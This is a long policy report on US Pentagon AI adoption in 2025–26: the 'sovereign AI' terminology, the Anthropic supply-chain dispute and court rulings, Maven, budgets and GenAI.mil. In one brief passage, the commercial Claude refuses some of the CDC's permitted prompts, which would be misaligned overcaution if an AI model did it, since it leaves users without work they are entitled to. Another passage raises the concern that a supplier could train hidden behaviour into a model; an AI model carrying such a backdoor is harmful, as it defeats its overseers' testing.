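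California Governor Gavin Newsom responded within a day, signing an order on 30 September under which state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". His office's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), described this as "declaring the obvious", and Newsom joked that super intelligence was clearly not coming from the White House.

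The order was partly a stunt, but Newsom signed it alongside new laws on AI. One of them bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss a worker. A company that must follow that law and also sells software to the Pentagon will need both vocabularies, much as Dickey predicted.

Newsom's order binds only California's agencies. Congress could do more to limit the new term, since only Congress can put it into statute. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on 1 December that he could guarantee Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI" starting in 2027. He made an exception for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

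Lieu cannot guarantee what his colleagues will do, and Kratsios's proposal will be the first test if it reaches them. But Lieu's rule would restore the distinction that the renaming order removed, by reserving "super intelligence" for systems that come close to the research definition. It would also leave Congress and the executive branch using the same words for different things. For example, Stanley would run a Super Intelligence Office but ask Congress to fund what the law still called artificial intelligence.

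## Supplier contracts and the meaning of "sovereign"

Neither Newsroom America's account of the release nor Vincent's follow-up eleven days later includes an official definition of "sovereign". In May, Stanley had applied the word to government computing centres. The Pentagon's contracts are a more useful guide to its meaning, because they determine what the military can do with a company's AI and who makes the final decision in a dispute.

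### Four things the word could mean

Governments mostly use "sovereign AI" to mean relying less on foreign companies. Nvidia, which sells the chips needed for AI infrastructure, describes it as a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. Vendors sometimes use the term more loosely. OpenAI has offered to help other countries build data centres at home, citing sovereignty over their data, although the model would still be OpenAI's.

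The usual meaning of "sovereign" doesn't help much to explain Stanley's sentence, because the United States already has most of the leading AI companies. If he wanted independence from anyone, it may have been from American suppliers.

The phrase also resembles earlier proposals for a state-led project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually run the effort to build superintelligence. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that China would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it.

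"Sovereign" could therefore mean at least four things:

- American-made: a US company developed the AI
- unrestricted: the Pentagon can use it for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier thinks
- government-run: it works on networks and machines that the government controls and the supplier cannot switch off
- government-owned: the government owns the code, the data and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which determine how it behaves

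An AI system can be sovereign in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose the Army leases a truck from its American manufacturer, parks it in a locked garage and holds the only key, but the lease forbids carrying explosives. The truck is American-made and the Army controls it, but the Army doesn't own it and would break the lease by loading it with shells. The Pentagon was in roughly this position with Anthropic's model, Claude, until early 2026.

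### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to integrate and optimise AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin wrote the order in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, and it describes in unusual detail how a commercial model gets into military systems.

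All four companies are American, so if "sovereign" only means American-made, the Pentagon had sovereign AI more than a year before Stanley promised it. The awards are also much smaller than a Manhattan Project would require. Two hundred million dollars over two years can buy access to models and a lot of engineers' time, but it is far too little to build a frontier laboratory.

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. Its terms restricted military use throughout, and the Pentagon did not treat those restrictions as a security risk at the time.

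Anthropic handed a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then tested it with prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. If they approved the model, it went into service and did not change after that. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a new one and send it through the tests again.

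The government did not dispute these facts, which matter for the government-run meaning because they show that the Pentagon already had a frontier model its supplier could not switch off. The Pentagon was less independent in hardware, since commercial cloud companies run many of the machines, and Stanley's planned computing centres would address that. Its arrangements with other laboratories may differ from the one with Anthropic. Suppliers, security levels and deployment methods vary across the Pentagon's networks, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

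### The fight over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon could run Claude without Anthropic's help, but it did not have permission to use it for everything. In autumn 2025 they began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but the Pentagon told it to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

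Lin recorded Anthropic's reasons from emails between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary to whom Stanley's office reports. Amodei said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. His concern about surveillance was partly that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible.

For example, an agency might buy location records for a million phones from a data broker. A few analysts could examine only a handful, but a model could work out where every owner sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. If buying the records is legal, a contract that allows all lawful uses probably allows this analysis too.

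Michael said in a declaration to the court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He objected to this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a software company answering the phone. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. The arrangement Michael described was a way to relax that policy in particular cases.

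Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised it with a software vendor, and the record doesn't show whether the concern was ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic had no objection to that use, which makes this incident much weaker evidence than the December meeting.

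In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept them. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Claude as too dangerous to use and the second would treat it as essential. The second threat shows that Hegseth was willing to consider taking control of a privately owned model without buying it.

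Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon's decision to give up Anthropic as a supplier is the best evidence that it uses "sovereign" to mean unrestricted. Hegseth had praised Anthropic's product to Amodei in person for its "exquisite capabilities", but the Pentagon gave it up over two contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

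Even when a contract permits a request, Claude can refuse it, because Anthropic also shapes the model's behaviour in training. Something like this happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. If the Pentagon wanted a model with no restrictions, it would have to look at how the company trained the model as well as at the contract.

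### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results.

Lin's case in California concerned a 2010 law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. It lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. The law also gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic had offered unrebutted evidence that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

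The Pentagon's account of the danger had changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Lin also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which he wrote of a new contract that "we are very close here". The email makes it hard to believe that Michael considered Anthropic a saboteur.

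The worry about new versions is more serious, because a company could train hidden behaviour into its next model and the Pentagon's tests might miss it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. If so, replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok would not reduce the risk. The Pentagon could eliminate it only by controlling the model's training, which would take it much closer to ownership.

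The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September the judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk.

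Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. She distinguished a supplier that might secretly break a system from one that says in advance what it won't do. The majority in effect answered that either kind of supplier can let a commander down.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argued for the majority's view a month before the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot become essential to a mission and also keep control over lawful military uses of its product.

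Anthropic's supporters in court included former service secretaries and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had also backed Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic told the court that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

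That argument was part of a 13 October petition for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

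For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling, still in effect in late September, stops it from enforcing the wider boycott. Lin also said the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. The courts disagreed about when it may label a supplier a security risk, but neither required the Pentagon to keep buying a model whose terms it disliked.

### Moving off Claude

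OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. Lin describes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Amodei was hardly neutral, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. Still, if OpenAI negotiated a safety layer, even a supplier that accepted the Pentagon's terms kept some influence over how its model behaves.

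Google followed with a deal for classified work in April. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says only that the new agreements "appear to" give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was done. He said the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved months earlier and that he expected to finish by the end of the month, Vincent reported. The Chief Information Officer's 180-day deadline had passed on 1 September, but Lin had already suspended the designation on which it was based.

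Michael's 90 percent figure is useful but rough. He gave it off the cuff, about a project he ran, and 90 percent of systems would differ from 90 percent of users or of the work they do. The last tenth could also be the hardest if the easy systems went first.

Toh and Mullins were more doubtful, writing in late October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems and that it was unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they link to for the struggle date from March, so Michael's claim is more recent evidence about the removal. His evidence that the replacements are as good is thin. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

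One official, however, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent anonymously that work that takes 20 minutes there takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's tools more than the models on them. For instance, GenAI.mil could not connect to the official's inbox or to other software, a problem that better contract terms would not have fixed.

The break with Anthropic was not complete either. In April, while the Pentagon was replacing Claude, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

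### Who owns what

Stanley's office oversees Maven Smart System but doesn't own it. Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies, although taxpayers paid for its development, according to Toh and Mullins. Making Maven a program of record would not change its ownership, because that status doesn't determine who holds the rights to the software.

Palantir got its role in Project Maven partly by accident. Google was the main industry partner when the project began in 2017, but it withdrew the next year after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Amazon, Microsoft and a computer-vision company called Clarifai also won work on the project. The Pentagon thus learned eight years before the Anthropic dispute that a supplier could withdraw for reasons of conscience.

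The government's control over the data varies by source. Maven holds information from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. The government presumably owns what its own sensors collect, but it buys from brokers on whatever terms it can negotiate. The War Data Platform, which Stanley's office runs itself, gives the government more control over the department's own records.

The models on Maven and GenAI.mil come from the laboratories. Vincent describes some of the newer ones as "military-tuned". Tuning means training an existing model further for a particular kind of work, and it doesn't by itself make the military the model's owner. If OpenAI tunes a version of ChatGPT on Pentagon documents, the Pentagon owns the documents and OpenAI owns the original model. The contract determines who owns the tuned weights, and Vincent doesn't say who that is. Claude Gov was also a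 version made for national security customers, but it was still Anthropic's product, under Anthropic's terms.

Open-weight models give the government another way to gain control, because anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and tune them. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence and national security agencies in November 2024. An agency that downloads Llama has a licence rather than ownership, but its copy keeps working if Meta changes its mind about military customers. This comes closer to sovereignty than the Pentagon's arrangement for Claude did, provided that the licence allows the agency's intended use and the model is good enough for it.

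The clearest case of government ownership would be a model the government trained for itself. The computing centres Stanley described in May could make that possible. If the government built them, hired the researchers and kept the weights, "sovereign" would be accurate in every sense on the list.

| Meaning of "sovereign" | Evidence from the contracts | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| American-made | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Palantir are all American | True since 2025, and it did not save Anthropic |
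| Unrestricted | Hegseth required "any lawful use" terms and dropped Anthropic for refusing them | Strong, though training can still limit a model |
| Government-run | Anthropic could not see, change or switch off Claude once the military had it | Good for Claude, weaker for hardware |
| Government-owned | Palantir owns Maven, and the main models come from private laboratories | Poor so far |

### Renting from several landlords

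Toh and Mullins think the Pentagon won its argument with Anthropic but missed the larger problem. They argue that the military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited ability to control or oversee the models, algorithms and data flows behind decisions about whom to strike. They trace this to a policy change that sped up in the 1980s and 1990s. During the Second World War, government planners told industry what to make and on what terms. Later governments outsourced technology development, hoping competition would make it cheaper and faster. The government lost much of its own expertise, and after the Cold War the industry consolidated into a few dominant firms.

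Michael agrees that the Pentagon had become too dependent, but his objection is that it had been "solely reliant on one model", as he told reporters. That would have been wrong even without the dispute. If the model had been Google's Gemini and Google had fallen behind, troops would have been stuck with second-rate AI. He wants the Pentagon to have several models because the leader changes every month or so. Hegseth's January strategy similarly calls for components that the Pentagon can replace.

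Michael has the stronger argument about models. Moving all of Maven's work off Claude within months would be impressive for any large organisation, and it suggests that models are replaceable in practice. A laboratory with three competitors on the same network has little power to dictate terms. The Pentagon also has more power over its suppliers than Toh and Mullins allow, since its measures threatened to cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

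But his answer doesn't apply to Palantir. If OpenAI doubled its price, the Pentagon could send more of Maven's work to Grok or Gemini, and most users would notice only that the answers read a little differently. To avoid the same increase from Palantir, the Pentagon would have to replace the software that holds the data, connects the sensors and displays the targets, and then retrain everyone who uses it, possibly during a war. Toh and Mullins link to a milder case in which the Navy could not move its custom cloud off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it.

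Using several models also does little to avoid restrictions that all the laboratories share. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which was a fair point in February. If two or three of them later adopted similar limits, perhaps because their employees insisted, as Google's did in 2018, the Pentagon would have the same dispute with more companies.

Toh and Mullins would have the military keep buying commercial technology, but they want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee the most important parts, starting with the data systems that models learn from. They admit that this would be inefficient at first and cost a lot before it paid off. It would also mean paying public employees to do work that companies already sell, and Stanley has been reluctant to compete with industry.

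## Strategy orders, programmes and budgets

When Stanley made his statement, the Pentagon had been under orders for ten months to adopt AI faster. On 9 January 2026 it issued three coordinated memos on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. One was Hegseth's six-page AI strategy, which had a classified annex.

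### What "AI-first" asks for

Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force "across all components, from front to back". In the Department of War memo, he wrote that staff should rebuild existing procedures the way they would have designed them if "current AI technology" had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to them.

Stanley said in September that commanders now get new satellite images in minutes, with possible targets already marked, instead of waiting hours, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A headquarters that still discusses those images at one meeting each morning has only added AI to an old procedure, whereas an AI-first headquarters would change the meeting too.

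The phrase "current AI technology" helps in interpreting Stanley's statement because it describes a goal the Pentagon could reach with models it can already buy. Hegseth's memo never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people at most mental work. The annex could mention either, but the public strategy is about using AI rather than inventing a more powerful kind.

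Hegseth also gave every service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to choose at least three AI projects to speed up. The Pentagon's cost assessment office would review the funding of any military exercise that made no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems.

### Seven projects and a July deadline

Each of the strategy's seven priority projects, which Hegseth called "Pace-Setting Projects", has one leader and a partner organisation that is supposed to use the result. The leaders had six months to arrange a first demonstration by real users. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) noted that these demonstrations were due in July 2026.

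| Project | Purpose | Public status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find, test and spread new ways of fighting with and against AI, by pairing elite units with technology companies | Still a competition in September |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes | Still "development and experimentation" in September |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-enabled simulations and link them more closely to development and operations | On the office's September list |
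| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | On the office's September list |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" | On the office's September list |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff leading AI models at all classification levels | In wide use for unclassified work |
| Enterprise Agents | Write a "playbook" for building and using AI agents in office work | On the office's September list |

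GenAI.mil has by far the clearest public record. By September it offered tools from OpenAI and xAI as well as Google's Gemini. Collins reported in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (2026) that a task force from Stanley's office was helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division use it. But Hegseth wanted the portal to work at all classification levels, which is much harder than offering it for unclassified work.

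The other six projects are difficult to judge from outside because their monthly reports go to Feinberg and Michael, not to the public. Even a project that met the July deadline might not be far along, because the strategy required just one demonstration by one partner, and a prototype is enough for that. Maven Smart System, the best evidence for Stanley's claim about prototypes, isn't one of the seven.

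### Speed as the measure of success

Hegseth gave Stanley's team 30 days to decide how to measure the speed of AI deployment in the seven projects, and told them to report at least monthly after that, according to Air University. The strategy also called for measures of "operational cycle time", roughly how long a unit takes to act on information. The department is supposed to rely mainly on usage measures designed by Stanley's office, and on measures of what each system does for people's missions, to decide which systems get more money and which to retire.

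This is better than funding a project because a general likes it, but usage is easy to misread. An analyst might query a tool ten times because it is useful or because the first nine answers were wrong, and the query log would look the same in both cases. Whether the mission measures can distinguish the two cases depends on how the office designs those measures.

Hegseth's most demanding target was for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. He told the CDAO to arrange this with its suppliers and to make it a primary criterion when buying models. Within those 30 days, someone would have to test each model and install it on networks that may have no connection to the internet.

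The Pentagon usually moved much more slowly. In September Stanley said it "could be 18 months" from a first call for proposals to an authority to operate, the approval software needs before it can run on the department's networks. The comparison is a little unfair, since an update from an existing supplier should not need a new contract. Newer buying methods had also cut the time needed to choose a vendor "from months to single-digit days". But Stanley called the approvals a bottleneck that was "really really hard to get around", and his office was still trying out AI tools to speed them up.

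Hegseth had identified the same problem in January. His list of "blockers" included network approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring. The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive the department's own rules on these matters but not requirements set by law.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what people intend, and on that reading he was accepting a risk that many researchers consider serious. In a bureaucracy, it can also mean that offices agree with each other. He didn't say which he meant, although the surrounding passage is about measuring speed, not how models behave.

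He also wanted the parts of an AI system to be replaceable "at commercial velocity", about as fast as the private market produces better ones. Program managers therefore have to require published interfaces between the parts, documented well enough for another company to add its own product without the main contractor's help. If a better tool for spotting vehicles came out, the Army could install it without asking the company that built the rest of the system. This rule, along with the order to write "any lawful use" into contracts, would give the Pentagon more control over its suppliers.

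### Maven becomes a program of record

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. In the memo, described in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), he wrote that this would turn Maven "from a promising initiative into an enduring, joint, and fully supported capability". Stanley said something similar about his whole office eight months later.

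The main financial change gives Maven its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Until then, Maven depended on a contract with Palantir, which the Pentagon signed in May 2024 for up to $480 million and raised a year later to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The contract ceiling limits how much the Pentagon may order but doesn't provide the money. With a budget line, the Pentagon routinely asks Congress for that money every year.

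Feinberg also promised "clear lines of accountability". Since about 2022, Maven had been divided among the CDAO, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the under secretary for intelligence. Feinberg moved the NGA's responsibilities for Maven Smart System to a program office inside the CDAO, and told the department to put all the system's contracts under an existing Army agreement. Michael's directorate took over deciding whether the system is secure enough to run, as DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported.

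Accountability for Maven is now clearer on paper, but by November Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was running it. The NGA used to approve Maven's security, but Michael is now in charge of both the people who approve it and the people who run the system. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop, without giving examples, that the rush had probably left "a lot of flaws" on the security side.

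Emelia Probasco, who studies military AI at Georgetown University, thinks making Maven a program of record was useful mainly as a signal. The armed services tend not to organise training and maintenance for a system until it has that status. But she also thinks Maven grew so quickly because it had very little structure, and would not have done so if it had been a program of record from the start. If she is right, the designation could slow Maven's improvement as well as make it permanent.

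The change could also tie the Pentagon more closely to Palantir. Feinberg asked Michael for a plan to speed up Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services. Maven might eventually move to a new office for that project, in which case Stanley would lose his best-known system. The former official said that if Palantir's product became the platform that all the others run on, it "would lock them in for a decade". Hegseth's rule about replaceable parts is supposed to prevent this, so Maven will be a key test of whether the Pentagon enforces it.

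It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline, which Feinberg had allowed Michael to adjust. Vincent reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) that wider licensing of Maven took effect on 1 October. That would fit with a completed transition but does not confirm one, because the Pentagon can buy more licences for software of any status.

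In August Feinberg also signed a memo on "Funding Palantir", which directed $244 million to the company through 2027, according to Jamison's *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (2026). Vincent reports in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026) that officials left many questions about the memo unanswered. Palantir does other work for the Pentagon, including on logistics, so Maven may get only part of the money. If most of it is for Maven, Feinberg was still funding the system by special order five months after he promised it a stable budget.

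### The money for 2026 and 2027

A figure in a defence budget may be a request, an authorisation or an appropriation, and only an appropriation provides money to spend. If the president requests $1 billion for data centres, the armed services committees might authorise $900 million and the appropriations committees provide $600 million. The Pentagon would have $600 million, but a news story could quote any of the three numbers.

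Congress passed both an authorisation act and an appropriations act for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The AI money is so scattered that it is hard to total. Hegseth planned to pay for his strategy from existing programmes across the services, a central reserve, and one-time money in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law of 2025. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* puts AI spending at $13.4 billion "this year alone", but does not specify whether the Pentagon requested or received that sum. The article's headline gives Maven $13 billion, ten times the contract's real ceiling, so the $13.4 billion figure is not safe to use either.

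The Pentagon was also slow to commit the one-time money. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, it had committed only half of the law's defence funds to contracts and other obligations, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. That figure covers ships and munitions as well as AI, but it is awkward for a strategy that relied on the law for quick results.

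For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, the administration wanted to repeat the method. Parts of its plan assumed that Congress would use reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, to pass another one-time bill with roughly $350 billion for defence. Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June, as Novelly reported in *'A terrible risk'* (2026). Their own bill moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the ordinary annual budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The authorisation act, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026), was also still a bill in the text dated 8 December.

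The available figures therefore come from different stages of the process, and nobody should add them together.

| Purpose | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying existing models | Up to $200 million for each of four AI companies; nearly $1.3 billion for Maven through 2029 | Contract ceilings |
| Palantir's software | $244 million through 2027 | Feinberg's order of August 2026 |
| Drones and autonomous weapons | $3 billion extra for the Defense Autonomous Working Group in fiscal 2027 | Senate committee's recommendation |
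| "Cybersecurity and autonomy" | $5.1 billion | Emergency request of June 2026 |
| Government computing centres | Unclear | Request before Congress in September 2026 |
| Research into more capable AI | No separate sum | The Senate committee's $203 billion for research covers all kinds of weapons and equipment |

The emergency request was for $87.6 billion, mostly to cover the Iran war and rebuild munitions stocks. It included no money specifically for AI software, although Trump had signed two directives that month telling agencies to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explained that this could cause problems because military headquarters mostly buy such software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs, and the war had drained those accounts. A headquarters with $10 million left in July might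 have to choose between renewing its planning software and sending people on exercises.

Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would benefit from the extra budget line he wants, as he acknowledged. Headquarters could also buy software with some of the $17.3 billion the request set aside for operating costs. Still, he describes a real weakness in the Pentagon's plans, because much of the AI it already uses competes with flight hours for money. Maven's own budget line should protect Maven from that competition.

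The sums for autonomy are larger but less clearly about AI. The Senate committee's $3 billion would go to several services for drones, which range from remote-controlled aircraft to weapons that find targets by themselves. The White House gave no detail on what its $5.1 billion would buy.

The funding that most closely matches Stanley's wording is for computing. In September, seven weeks before Stanley's statement, Michael's deputy James Mazol spoke at a conference where Stanley also appeared. Mazol said that one of the Pentagon's main aims in Congress was to fund AI Arsenal, a programme for "sovereign data centers", which he loosely described as "government-owned, contractor-operated" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

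This is the closest thing to an official definition of "sovereign". Mazol said that the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. If AI Arsenal is funded, a company's staff could train or adapt a model inside a government building, using classified data that stays there. Stanley seemed content for companies to own the software. In September he called the Pentagon "a commercial-first organization" and said that instead of owning software, "I'll pay a license for that", but he added that the department would customise commercial models with its own data and build its own tools where necessary.

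### A committee on AGI, and a proposal to build one

Congress has come closer than the Pentagon's leaders to asking about superintelligence. In July 2025 Senator Rounds (2025) introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that by December negotiators on the fiscal 2026 authorisation act had renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but that AGI was still part of its job.

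U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the committee to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or reach AGI. The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to such systems and study how rivals such as China might use them. Its strategy for adopting advanced AI has to consider how commanders can override the AI and what money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

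Congress told Hegseth to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, with Feinberg and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. Stanley is a member. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and Feinberg must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the committee's creation or any meetings, though Congress's schedule called for at least two meetings by early October. The members are senior officials who see each other often, and Congress did not require them to meet in public, so they may have begun without announcing it. If January passes without a report, that will be much stronger evidence of neglect than the lack of an announcement.

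Even a very active committee would be preparing for more advanced AI, not building it. The other provisions of the act that LawAI, a legal research group, singled out are also about managing AI. They cover model assessment, test environments, security rules for suppliers and waivers of the policy on autonomous weapons.

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina went further and proposed that the CDAO run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to define levels of AGI, hold war games about AGI and plan for emergencies. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would also have the office assess whether the Pentagon should create its own highly secure project to develop AGI.

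Harrigan is unlikely to have asked for a study of whether to start such a project if he knew that one was already running, though he might not know about a secret one. The House bill of 8 December has no section with his amendment's title in the part where he wanted to put it, but negotiators could have moved some of the amendment elsewhere.

Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models suits a customer who doesn't want to fall behind. It is also hard to reconcile with a search for superintelligence, which would call for access before the public release.

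### How much of the statement the documents support

The orders and budgets give Stanley's claim about prototypes solid support for Maven, some for GenAI.mil and much less for the other priority projects. In its statement on the fiscal 2027 bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticised the Pentagon as a whole for "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies".

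The word "sovereign" fits the data centres that the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund, but not the software it licenses. No public order or identifiable budget line provides for superintelligence as researchers use the term.

In his March memo, Feinberg had promised "decision advantage across all domains", a more modest goal than superiority in every domain. Stanley controls neither the $42 billion for shipbuilding nor the $47.2 billion for extra munitions in the Senate committee's bill.

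## Records of use in daily work and in the Iran war

A tool is no longer experimental once people rely on it for important work, whatever its status in the budget. Pentagon officials have published many figures for the number of staff who use their AI, and the war with Iran tested Maven Smart System much more severely than a trial could have.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

James Mazol, Emil Michael's deputy, said at a conference in September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the Pentagon were using generative AI when Trump's second term began in January 2025. He said they had "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

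GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. In May, Stanley said it had more than 1.2 million users. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put the number at 1.5 million in June, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July.

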